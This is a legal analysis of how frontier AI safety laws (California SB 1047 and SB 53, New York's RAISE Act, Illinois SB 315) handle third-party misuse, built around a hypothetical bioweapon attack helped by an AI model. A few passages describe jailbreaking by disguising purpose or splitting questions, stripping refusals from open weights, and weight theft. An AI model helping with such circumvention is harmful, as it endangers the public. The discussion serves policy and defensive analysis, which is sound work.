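# Third-party misuse in frontier AI safety laws: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and related bills

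## Who is responsible when someone else misuses a product?

Frontier AI safety laws regulate the companies that train the most powerful AI models, usually those that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, aimed at mass-casualty attacks and billion-dollar losses. In many of these scenarios, someone other than the model's developer causes the harm. That person may be a customer, someone who has altered the model, or someone who has stolen it. Such third-party misuse raises the question, much older than AI, of how far a careless party is responsible for someone else's crime.

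Suppose that a man with poor laboratory skills tries to make a biological weapon and fails. He then asks an AI model for help. Its answers correct his errors and supply the steps he could not manage, and the weapon he makes kills 120 people. The company that developed the model never met him and did not want this to happen. The man is clearly guilty, but he is likely to be dead, in prison or without money, so the victims' families will try to hold the company responsible, and the state's attorney general may do the same.

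### The elements of negligence

The families' most natural claim is negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed the victims a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, that the breach caused the deaths, and that courts award damages for that kind of loss. California imposes a general duty of care under section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care or skill in managing their property or person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee restated this rule in its analysis of SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

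Nobody would dispute the loss of 120 lives. Whether the developer breached its duty of care depends on what it did before the attack: whether it tested the model's ability to help with weapons, what the tests showed, and which safeguards it then added or left out. If it took every reasonable precaution, it was not negligent, despite the deaths.

The developer would first argue that it owed the victims no duty. *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, identifies two powerful defensive arguments in cases of this type: nobody has a general duty to take active steps to protect another person, and the criminal's act comes between the defendant and the harm. The developer would compare itself to a bystander at a murder. The families would reply that, unlike a bystander, the developer built the tool the murderer used and put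 it on the market.

Causation has two parts, the first of which is factual cause. Conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it or, under another common test, if it was a substantial factor in bringing the harm about. The families must show that the missing precaution would have made a difference, not just that the killer found the model useful. If a better-guarded model would have refused him and he would then have given up, the company's carelessness is a factual cause of the deaths. If he would have found the same answers in a textbook within the week, the claim will probably fail.

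Proximate cause is the legal limit on factual causes, which can run back indefinitely and may include even the shop that sold the man his glassware and the teacher who taught him biology. Courts usually set the limit by asking what was foreseeable, or which risks made the conduct careless. Suppose the company's only fault was to skip a check on the model's advice about drug doses, and that doing the check would have delayed the release until after the attack, so the 120 victims would have lived. The check was meant to stop patients taking the wrong dose, so a court would be unlikely to hold the company liable for a biological attack because it skipped the check.

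A superseding cause is a later act, often a crime, that relieves the earlier careless party of liability. The idea is intuitively appealing. According to the Tulane article, first-year law students typically begin by doubting that a merely negligent defendant should ever be liable when a criminal directly caused the harm.

### When a crime breaks the chain

Courts once automatically treated a later crime as a superseding cause. The best-known statement of the modern rule is in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute on which state courts often draw. Under section 448, a crime supersedes the negligence that created the opportunity for it, unless the negligent person realised, or should have realised, that such an opportunity might arise and that someone might use it to commit such a crime. Under section 449, the crime is no defence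 if its likelihood is what made the conduct negligent. For example, a hotel that gives a guest's room key to a stranger is negligent because the stranger may be a thief, so the theft does not excuse the hotel.

The Restatement (Third) reaches much the same result more directly. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, another person's misconduct. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Under either version, if releasing the model without safeguards was careless because someone might use it to build a weapon, the man's crime does not by itself free the developer from liability.

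A reasonably foreseeable crime by someone else does not generally shield a negligent defendant from liability. The Colorado Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Ekberg v. Greene* is an ordinary example. A jury had found Greene negligent over the installation of a heater, the security of a restroom, or both. The court of appeals left that finding in place but reversed the verdict. Its only reason was that the negligence was not the proximate cause of the injuries. The Supreme Court started from the general rule and found enough evidence of proximate cause to support the jury's verdict.

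In California, the defendant must prove the defence. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction, requires the defendant to show that a third party committed a crime or intentional act after the defendant's own conduct, and that the defendant did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit that type of act. A company that tests its models for help with biological weapons would struggle to prove that it could not foresee a biological attack, because its test results would be evidence that it had considered one.

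Some cases still support the defence, however. The Judicial Council of California cites *Koepke v. Loo* (1993) under the instruction, and in that case the Court of Appeal still treated criminal conduct as ordinarily superseding any earlier negligence. *Kane v. Hartford Accident and Indemnity Co.* (1979) accepted that the old rule had become less rigid, but still required "a particular and foreseeable hazard inflicted upon a member of a foreseeable class". A developer could argue from these cases that a general worry about misuse is not a particular hazard, and that the public at large is too broad to count as a foreseeable class. The strength of that argument would depend on how specific the company's own warnings had been.

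The type of claim may also matter. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), someone threw concrete at a truck and the plaintiffs sued over the design of the windshield. The Court of Appeal held that jury instruction 433 did not belong in that design-defect case because it set a heightened standard of foreseeability that did not apply to such claims. The thrower also had not picked his target because of any flaw in the windshield. The man with the biological weapon did take advantage of what the model would tell him, so the instruction fits his case better, at least if the claim is negligence.

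### Four routes to misuse

Reasonable care depends on what the company was in a position to do, and that varies with how the man obtained his help.

Someone who misuses a hosted model may simply have asked it for help. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its business partners operate, and the user sees only the answers. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with separate software, keep records, close an account, or withdraw the model from service. Building a weapon takes many questions, so the developer has many chances to notice the misuse.

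He may have met a refusal and found a way round it, for instance by disguising his purpose or by splitting one dangerous question into several that look harmless. Engineers call this jailbreaking. The developer still has all the controls that come with hosting, and it can also hire people to attack the safeguards before release and then fix the gaps they find. But the legal argument changes, because the company can now point to a safeguard that he deliberately defeated. The families would answer that the company did not take reasonable care if an amateur could defeat its safeguard in an afternoon.

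A developer is much less able to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, one whose weights it has published. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model in private and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot see what these users ask, cut off their access or recall the copies. Before publishing, it can still choose what material to leave out of the training data, test versions of the model without safeguards, and decide whether to publish the weights at all.

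Theft causes the same loss of control without the developer's consent. Once an intruder or a dishonest employee has copied the weights, refusals, monitoring and account bans do little to prevent misuse. The company's role is security, which includes who can access the files, how it watches for large transfers and how quickly it raises the alarm. There may also be two crimes by different people, since the thief may not be the person who makes the weapon. Under section 449, a court would have to ask whether weak security was negligent because of what a thief, or a buyer of the stolen weights, might do.

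California's legislators took account of these differences in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Developers would have had to be able to shut down training runs and models they still controlled, but not copies held by other people. Their duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse would have covered those copies too.

### Duties before harm, penalties after it, and private suits

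Negligence law does its work after someone has suffered an injury and sued. A legislature can add to it at several points.

The law can impose duties that apply before any harm occurs. The three enacted laws mainly do this; the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as oversight legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. For example, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers face these penalties for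 missing documents, false statements, late reports and broken commitments. A developer can therefore owe a penalty for never publishing its framework, even if no attack took place. After an attack that killed 120 people, a developer may owe the state nothing if it had published an honest framework, followed it and reported the deaths on time.

A legislature can also tie a developer's penalty to the harm that followed. Under SB 1047, if a developer's violation caused death, bodily harm or property damage, California's attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a subsequent violation. For a model with a computing bill of $200 million, the maximum for a first violation would have been $20 million. Even after a death, the state would have had to prove that the developer had broken one of the bill's duties.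 The same limits would have applied to violations that caused no harm but created an imminent threat to public safety.

The original version of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) combined elements of both approaches. It barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the act's term for mass casualties or very costly damage. Penalties depended on severity, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists this ban under the heading of strict liability, which is misleading because strict liability means liability without fault, and a company that creates an unreasonable risk is at fault.

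Finally, a statute could change the families' own lawsuit by giving them a new right to sue, barring the suit if the developer had met certain conditions, or sparing them from proving carelessness. The amended New York act expressly creates no private right of action, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act. The families would still sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, although a breach of a safety statute, or a clause preserving other remedies, may affect their case.

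### The main texts and their status

Of the five main texts, only California's SB 53 binds developers in December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024).

The New York act has the more complicated history. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) lists the original text as effective on 19 March, eight days before that signature, so it is safer to describe it as "repealed and replaced" than as "never in force". To prepare for the new version, New York opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Infobae's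 *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, on 6 July according to Wilson Sonsini (2026) and 7 July according to Latham & Watkins. The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* matches the one in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it virtually identical to California's. The 120 deaths in the hypothetical exceed the casualty figure in every text that sets one. SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number.

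| Text | Date and status in December 2026 | Harm threshold | Causal phrase | Enforcer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Legislature passed it in August 2024; governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024; never law | Mass casualties; for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, alternatively at least $500 million in damage; or comparably grave harm | "caused or materially enabled" | California Attorney General, had it become law | California Legislature; CalMatters |
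| RAISE Act as passed (New York) | Legislature passed it in June 2025; governor signed it in December 2025; the March 2026 amendment repealed and replaced it | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage | "caused or materially enabled" | New York Attorney General | New York State Senate; Cooley |
| SB 53 (California) | Governor signed it on 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | "materially contribute" | California Attorney General | Future of Privacy Forum; Davis Wright Tremaine; Cooley |
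| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Governor signed it on 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | "materially contribute" | New York Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services handles registration and reports | New York State Senate; Cooley |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Governor signed it in July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | "materially contribute" | Illinois Attorney General | Illinois General Assembly; Davis Wright Tremaine; Latham & Watkins |

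## What would SB 1047 have required of developers whose models others misused?

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a very large AI model to take reasonable care to prevent anyone from using it to cause a catastrophe. The bill applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Legislators amended it several times between February and August 2024, and many of the changes concerned how closely a model or its developer had to be connected to the harm.

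### From "hazardous capability" to "materially enabled"

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate had amended it three times by mid-April, according to the cover page of Wiener, Roth and Stern's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The early drafts relied on the idea of a "hazardous capability". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March draft, explained that a model had such a capability if someone could use it to cause a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without it. The listed harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure costing at least $500 million.

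This test compares the attack with what the attacker could have done without the model. The man in the hypothetical had already failed on his own, so the model that helped him kill 120 people would probably have met the test. The same model might not have met it if an experienced weapons scientist had used it to save a few hours of reading.

The March draft also referred directly to the person misusing the model. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent "an individual" from using its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm, or from using it to make another model for that purpose. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data).

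In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed dropping the hazardous-capability test. One reason was that the draft switched between "hazardous capability" and "critical harm" and defined the second by pointing to the first. The other was that the test's comparison excused too much. The committee warned that the bill might not have covered an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had only meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee wrote a narrower exclusion for public information and made the general test whether the model "caused or enabled" the harm.

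"Enabled" on its own is very broad. A model that tidied up the man's shopping list would in some sense have enabled his attack. The enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed and sent to the governor, therefore uses "caused or materially enabled". Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) attaches that phrase to most of the developer's duties but never defines it. "Materially" must exclude trivial help, but the bill doesn't set a threshold. A few clauses about testing still use the older wording, "causing or enabling", which probably makes little difference because the definition of critical harm already contains "materially".

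The June rewrite also removed the references to an individual who uses the model. The bill still covered misuse, because when a model enables a harm, someone else is usually using it to commit that harm. The definition of a reportable safety incident continued to list theft and malicious use of the model's weights.

### The duties that reached misuse

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model, and any copies it controlled, against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to be reasonable and suited to the risks, including attacks by "advanced persistent threats", which are expert, well-resourced adversaries who try to establish themselves inside an organisation's systems. If someone had stolen the weights, the attorney general would have looked at this duty first.

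The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish a redacted version. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and how its tests accounted for later modifications to the model. The bill defined these to include fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools or data, and removing its safeguards. A developer would therefore have had to consider what its model could do for a weapon-maker after someone had trained away its refusals. It would also have had to consider whether someone could use the model itself to make those modifications or to create another covered model.

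Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would then have had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. This duty would have extended to "covered model derivatives", the bill's term for copies and certain modified versions, including those held by other people.

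The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could accurately trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. The March draft extended this duty to tracing "any user responsible", but the June rewrite removed those words. The enrolled bill would thus have helped to establish which model the man used without requiring the developer to help identify him. For a hosted model, ordinary account records might identify both the model and the user. For published weights running on a private computer, a developer could do much less, which may be why the bill required traceability only as far as reasonably possible.

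If safeguards still left an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, the bill prohibited the developer from making it available to the public or to customers. The developer also could not use the model, except for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Earlier drafts required developers to "refrain from initiating" such use. The Assembly committee worried that "refrain" might only require a company to try its best, and replaced it with a plain prohibition.

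Some duties would have continued after release. Every year, the developer would have had to review its safeguards, hire an independent auditor (starting in 2026), and send the attorney general a statement signed by a senior officer. The statement would have had to assess the risk that the developer's protocol would not prevent critical harm even if everyone followed it. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident affecting the model or a derivative it controlled within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened.

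### The August amendments and the ordinary tort standard

Wiener made the last large set of changes in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. The changes appeared in drafts dated 19 and 22 August (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2024), and the Legislature passed the bill a week later.

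The most important change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The June text required a developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. Under that draft, this did not mean full or practical certainty, but the developer still had to give assurance about a result, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. Under the August wording, a company that had tested its model thoroughly but missed one unusual way it could help someone make a weapon could have defended itself by showing that its tests were as good as a reasonable company's. Calvin gave a similar reason for the change, writing that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers could not foresee every harm.

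The amended bill also listed factors for a court to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. The comparison with other developers could have helped or hurt a developer. Only a handful of companies train models of this size, so if they all had weak safeguards, a developer could have cited the others as evidence that its own were normal.

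A second amendment excluded harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. It linked the harm to the developer's actions, whereas the original test linked it to the model. Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. The developer would not be responsible if that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch and access to the developer's model did not help. The word "storage" covers theft, since a company that stores its weights carelessly may materially enable what a thief does with them.

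The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges applying the exclusion would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause" of the harm, meaning that the attacker would not have caused the harm without that act. This is one of the two usual tests for factual cause. However, the enrolled text does not contain the phrase "but-for cause", and "materially enabled" could be broader. A court might decide that a model materially enabled an attack by making it much easier, even if a determined attacker would eventually have managed without it.

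The third change concerned penalties. Under the June version, courts could issue orders and award damages only after harm or in the face of an imminent risk, but that condition did not clearly apply to civil penalties. Under the enrolled bill, developers could face penalties for breaking the safety duties only if the violation caused actual harm or an imminent danger to the public. The bill no longer set an express condition like this for court orders, although Calvin noted that existing California law already reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The bill kept separate penalties, which did not depend on harm, for mistreating whistleblowers and for certain violations by auditors and by companies that rent out computing power.

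The sponsors claimed that SB 1047 left developers under the ordinary tort standard. According to their summary, developers were already liable for failing to take reasonable care, and the bill only made that liability clearer. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, likewise called reasonable care the common-law default and added that nobody would have to "prove" anything.

The claim is right about safeguards, because the bill required reasonable care in choosing them and the factors for judging that care resemble the evidence lawyers would bring in a negligence case. But the bill would have added a good deal to existing law. A developer sued for negligence could argue that it owed the victims no duty, whereas the bill imposed duties directly and let the attorney general enforce them. Many of these duties, such as hiring an auditor and reporting incidents within 72 hours, did not depend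 on what a reasonable company would do. A developer that skipped the audit because it thought its own staff were better qualified would have broken the law even if a jury thought its safeguards excellent. The attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court, but the developer would have had to document its tests and sign annual statements long before anyone sued.

The ban on release is harder to classify. It would have applied if there was "an unreasonable risk", and did not mention how carefully the developer had looked for that risk. The attorney general could have argued that a dangerous release was unlawful even if reasonable testing had not revealed the danger. The developer would have replied that courts normally judge whether a risk was unreasonable by what a sensible person could have known at the time. The developer's argument seems stronger because the August amendments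 were meant to protect developers from unforeseeable harms, but the text is ambiguous.

### Who answers for a modified model

Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, they would not have counted as a developer and would have had none of a developer's duties.

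Suppose a medical software company spends $400,000 fine-tuning a covered model to answer doctors' questions and accidentally weakens its refusals. Someone then uses this version to make a weapon. The software company would have no duties as a developer under the bill, so the attorney general would look at whether the original developer took reasonable care to test how the model behaved after fine-tuning and to choose safeguards with that in mind.

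If a technology company spent $40 million and 4 × 10^25 operations fine-tuning the same model, it would create a new covered model and would have to write its own protocol, run its own tests and decide whether release was safe. The Assembly committee described responsibility as switching to the company that did the fine-tuning. But the original developer may have kept some responsibility, because its tests still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model. If the original model had supplied most of the dangerous ability, the attorney general could have argued that it too had materially enabled the harm.

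The August amendments added the $10 million floor, which Calvin presented as a permanent protection for the open-source community. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar amount. According to Calvin, a person would have had duties only if they did the whole $10 million of fine-tuning themselves, so earlier spending by others on a model they downloaded would not count.

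The amendment seems to have introduced a drafting error. The enrolled bill defines one kind of derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes the $400,000 medical model, although that is the kind of small modification the original developer was supposed to answer for. The June draft had no such cost condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeated the definition as written. The legal blog Inside Global Tech instead described it as fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost of more than $10 million, which is essentially the definition of a new covered model.

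A court would probably have found a way around the problem. The bill instructed courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the sponsors' summary described derivatives simply as copies or modified versions of a covered model. The original developer also had duties concerning the original model, which could have materially enabled the harm through its modified copy. The definitions also left another gap. If computing had become cheap enough that fine-tuning a model with 4 × 10^25 operations cost only $8 million, the result would have cost too little to count as a new covered model and used too many operations to count as a fine-tuned derivative.

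### What the attorney general could have recovered

The percentage-based penalty for a violation that caused harm was one of the remedies in the enrolled bill. Earlier drafts had calculated the penalty from the full cost of developing the model, excluding labour. The final version based it only on the cost of the computing power used in training, and applied it only to violations on or after 1 January 2026.

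The penalty clause required a closer causal link than the duties did. It referred to a violation that "causes" death or other harm, without adding "or materially enables". If the developer had skipped its annual audit and the man had then used the model to kill 120 people, the model might have materially enabled the deaths. But the missing audit would have caused them only if an auditor would have found the weakness and the company would have fixed it. If the violation had not caused the harm, the state would have had to show that the violation was itself an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty did not require a critical harm, however, so one death caused by a violation would have been enough.

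The attorney general could also have sought monetary damages, which were not subject to the percentage limits. After a mass killing, damages could easily have exceeded the penalty. The June version provided for damages "to persons aggrieved", but the enrolled bill did not specify who would receive them. The sponsors' summary described the damages as redress for harm caused by violations, which suggests that the victims would have benefited, even though only the attorney general could bring the action. Penalties would have gone into a state law-enforcement fund.

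A court could have awarded punitive damages under section 3294(a) of the Civil Code, which reserves them for oppression, fraud or malice. It could also have issued injunctions, declared the parties' rights, awarded lawyers' fees and granted any other relief it considered appropriate. Earlier drafts mentioned deleting a model and its weights. The August amendments removed that reference, but the attorney general could still have asked for deletion under the provision for other appropriate relief.

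Developers could not have used contracts to pass this liability to their customers. The enrolled bill voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation or shifted it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products or services. A developer could not, for example, have required businesses using its model to reimburse it for penalties under the act. It could still have prohibited customers from working on weapons and closed the accounts of those who did. It could probably also have bought insurance, because an insurer takes on the risk in exchange for a premium, not access to a model.

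The bill also addressed companies that might put a risky model in a subsidiary with no money. A court would have had to hold affiliated companies jointly liable, as far as the law allowed, if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would have frustrated recovery.

### The objection about open-weight models

The bill's opponents argued that a developer cannot foresee or control what others do with a model after it publishes the weights. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, and that no developer could foresee every harmful use, let alone block it. It also argued that the threat of liability for other people's conduct would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had earlier complained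 to the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm by third parties and many inconceivable ones.

Some of the Assembly committee's analysis supported them. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe after fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. It cited a leaked and possibly unreliable specification suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. It also cited OpenAI's guidance, which indicated that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By these figures, someone could alter a model using about one 65-millionth as much text as was used to train it. The committee responded by letting a state agency adjust the threshold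 as evidence accumulated.

The sponsors replied that the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, so publishing weights would not by itself have violated it. They added that small-scale fine-tuners had no duties, that reasonable care did not require a developer to prevent every misuse, and that the August exclusion protected a developer whose model had not really helped the attacker. The Chamber of Commerce's description of liability "automatically defaulting" to the developer referred to an earlier draft. It does not fit the enrolled bill, under which a developer that had broken no duty was not liable for a user's crime.

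These replies address foresight better than control. A developer can foresee that someone may want help with a biological weapon without predicting which person will attack which city. The bill named that danger and would have required the developer to test for it. But a company that finds the danger in an open-weight model has few ways to reduce it that will still work once the weights are published. Calvin's example of a bad actor who could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch does not address the harder case, in which the attacker could not have done so.

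The bill might therefore have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of sufficiently capable models. If filtering the training data still left an unreasonable risk, the developer would have had to keep the weights private. The sponsors could fairly say that this was the bill's purpose, and that a company should not give everyone permanent access to a model that could help kill thousands of people. Opponents could also fairly object that the sponsors had understated the effect on open-weight development. The number of models affected would have depended mostly on how courts weighed the benefits of publication against a small chance of a very large disaster, and the bill gave them little guidance.

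### Why the governor vetoed the bill

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models, and he did not give third-party misuse as a reason for his veto. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialised ones might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill because it did not account for whether a company deployed its system in a high-risk environment, used it for critical decisions or gave it sensitive data, so a large model would face stringent standards even for the most basic functions.

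Newsom also objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and how their capabilities were developing, and he pointed to work under way at the US AI Safety Institute and in California's own agencies. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need to legislate without Congress.

In his veto message, Newsom came closest to addressing misuse when he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He did not explain whether the bad actors were criminals who use AI, companies that release it recklessly, or both. He did not discuss open-weight models, fine-tuning or the phrase "materially enabled" in the message, nor did he argue that a developer should be free of responsibility for a user's crime. In a statement that the California State Senate published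 after the veto, Calvin called the decision an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with public safety.

Newsom mainly objected that the bill wrongly equated a model's size with its risk. The coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made that argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, saying that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Newsom did not adopt the Chamber's later argument that liability belongs with the malicious user.

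## How did New York's RAISE Act treat an "intervening human actor"?

Like SB 1047, New York's original RAISE Act covered harm that a developer had "caused or materially enabled". Unlike the other main texts, it also had a rule for harm that another person inflicts. Legislators tightened the rule three days before they passed the bill in June 2025, and the amendment that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed it.

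The rule on intervening human actors was the last sentence of the act's definition of critical harm. Mass casualties or billion-dollar losses counted as critical harm only if they had one of two origins. Either someone had made or used a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon, or a model had acted without meaningful human intervention and done something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Third-party misuse mostly fell under the weapons category. If a hacker used a model to plan a $2 billion cyberattack and directed each step himself, the harm would have been outside the definition. It is less clear whether the definition would have covered the attack if he had given the model one malicious instruction and left it to work alone, because the act did not explain how much human involvement was "meaningful".

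### The first test: "substantially easier or more likely"

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. In the original text published by the New York State Senate, harm by an "intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict the harm. The bill did not define "intervening human actor", but the phrase would naturally cover a customer, a thief or someone who had modified the model.

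A court would have compared the attack with what the attacker could have done without the developer, as under the early drafts of SB 1047. The New York test did not depend on whether the developer had been careless or could have foreseen the attack. A developer with excellent safeguards could therefore have counted as enabling a critical harm, but it would have owed a penalty only if it had also broken one of its duties.

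The wording left open whether "substantially" applied to "more likely" as well as to "easier". Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of success alone and a 12 percent chance with the model's help. The model makes success more likely, but if he succeeds, there is only a one-in-six chance that he would have failed without it. A court would probably have applied "substantially" to both, because the definition already required the developer to have materially enabled the harm.

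Open States' *S 6953* (2025) dates the bill's second print to 3 June and its third, the B print, to 9 June. The second print, also available from the New York State Senate, still had the original test. Both houses passed the B print on 12 June.

| | March 2025 print | 3 June 2025 print | B print, passed 12 June 2025 | Amendment signed 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's acts that could lead to the harm | Creation, use, storage or release | Creation, use, storage or release | Use, storage or release | Development, storage, use or deployment |
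| Rule for an intervening human actor | "Substantially easier or more likely" | "Substantially easier or more likely" | Substantial factor, probable consequence and preventability | None |
| Ban on deployment that creates an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5 and 15 percent of the computing cost of training | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

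Several other changes in the B print favoured developers. Training a model no longer counted among the acts that could lead to critical harm. The sponsors removed two provisions, one on contracts that shift liability and one on affiliated companies, that closely resembled SB 1047's. They also added a clause preserving a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

### The three conditions of June 2025

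AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the bill's B print in full. The B print counted harm by an intervening human actor only if the developer's activities were "a substantial factor" in bringing it about, the actor's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

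This rule was part of a definition, so the attorney general would presumably have had to prove all three conditions whenever the case depended on critical harm. In California, by contrast, the defendant must prove a superseding cause. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* nevertheless presents New York's rule as a legal defence.

The substantial-factor condition added little to the ordinary tests for factual cause, and it overlapped with "materially enabled". The change from the earlier prints would have mattered most if the attacker could have succeeded without the model, but more slowly. If the model cut the attacker's work from two years to two months, it made the attack substantially easier, but the developer could still argue that the model was not a substantial factor because the attacker would have carried out the attack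 anyway.

Most disputes would probably have been about "probable consequence". In ordinary negligence law, a crime can be foreseeable without being likely. Theft is foreseeable when a hotel gives a stranger a guest's key, even though most strangers would not steal. Unlikely events matter more when the possible harm is very large. If releasing a model created a 2 percent chance of an attack that would kill 120 people, the expected loss would be 2.4 lives, and a jury could easily find the developer careless for leaving out a cheap safeguard. But few people would call an attack with a 2 percent chance a probable consequence.

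A developer would have argued for this everyday meaning, and the text gave it some support. The phrase already contained "reasonably foreseeable", so "probable" would have been redundant if it meant the same thing. The attorney general could have replied that lawyers have long used "natural and probable consequences" to describe proximate cause without requiring odds above 50 percent.

The attorney general could also have argued about what had to be probable, because the condition referred to the actor's conduct, which a court could describe broadly or narrowly. Any particular user is unlikely to kill 120 people, but if a model has 100 million users, some will almost certainly ask it for help with weapons.

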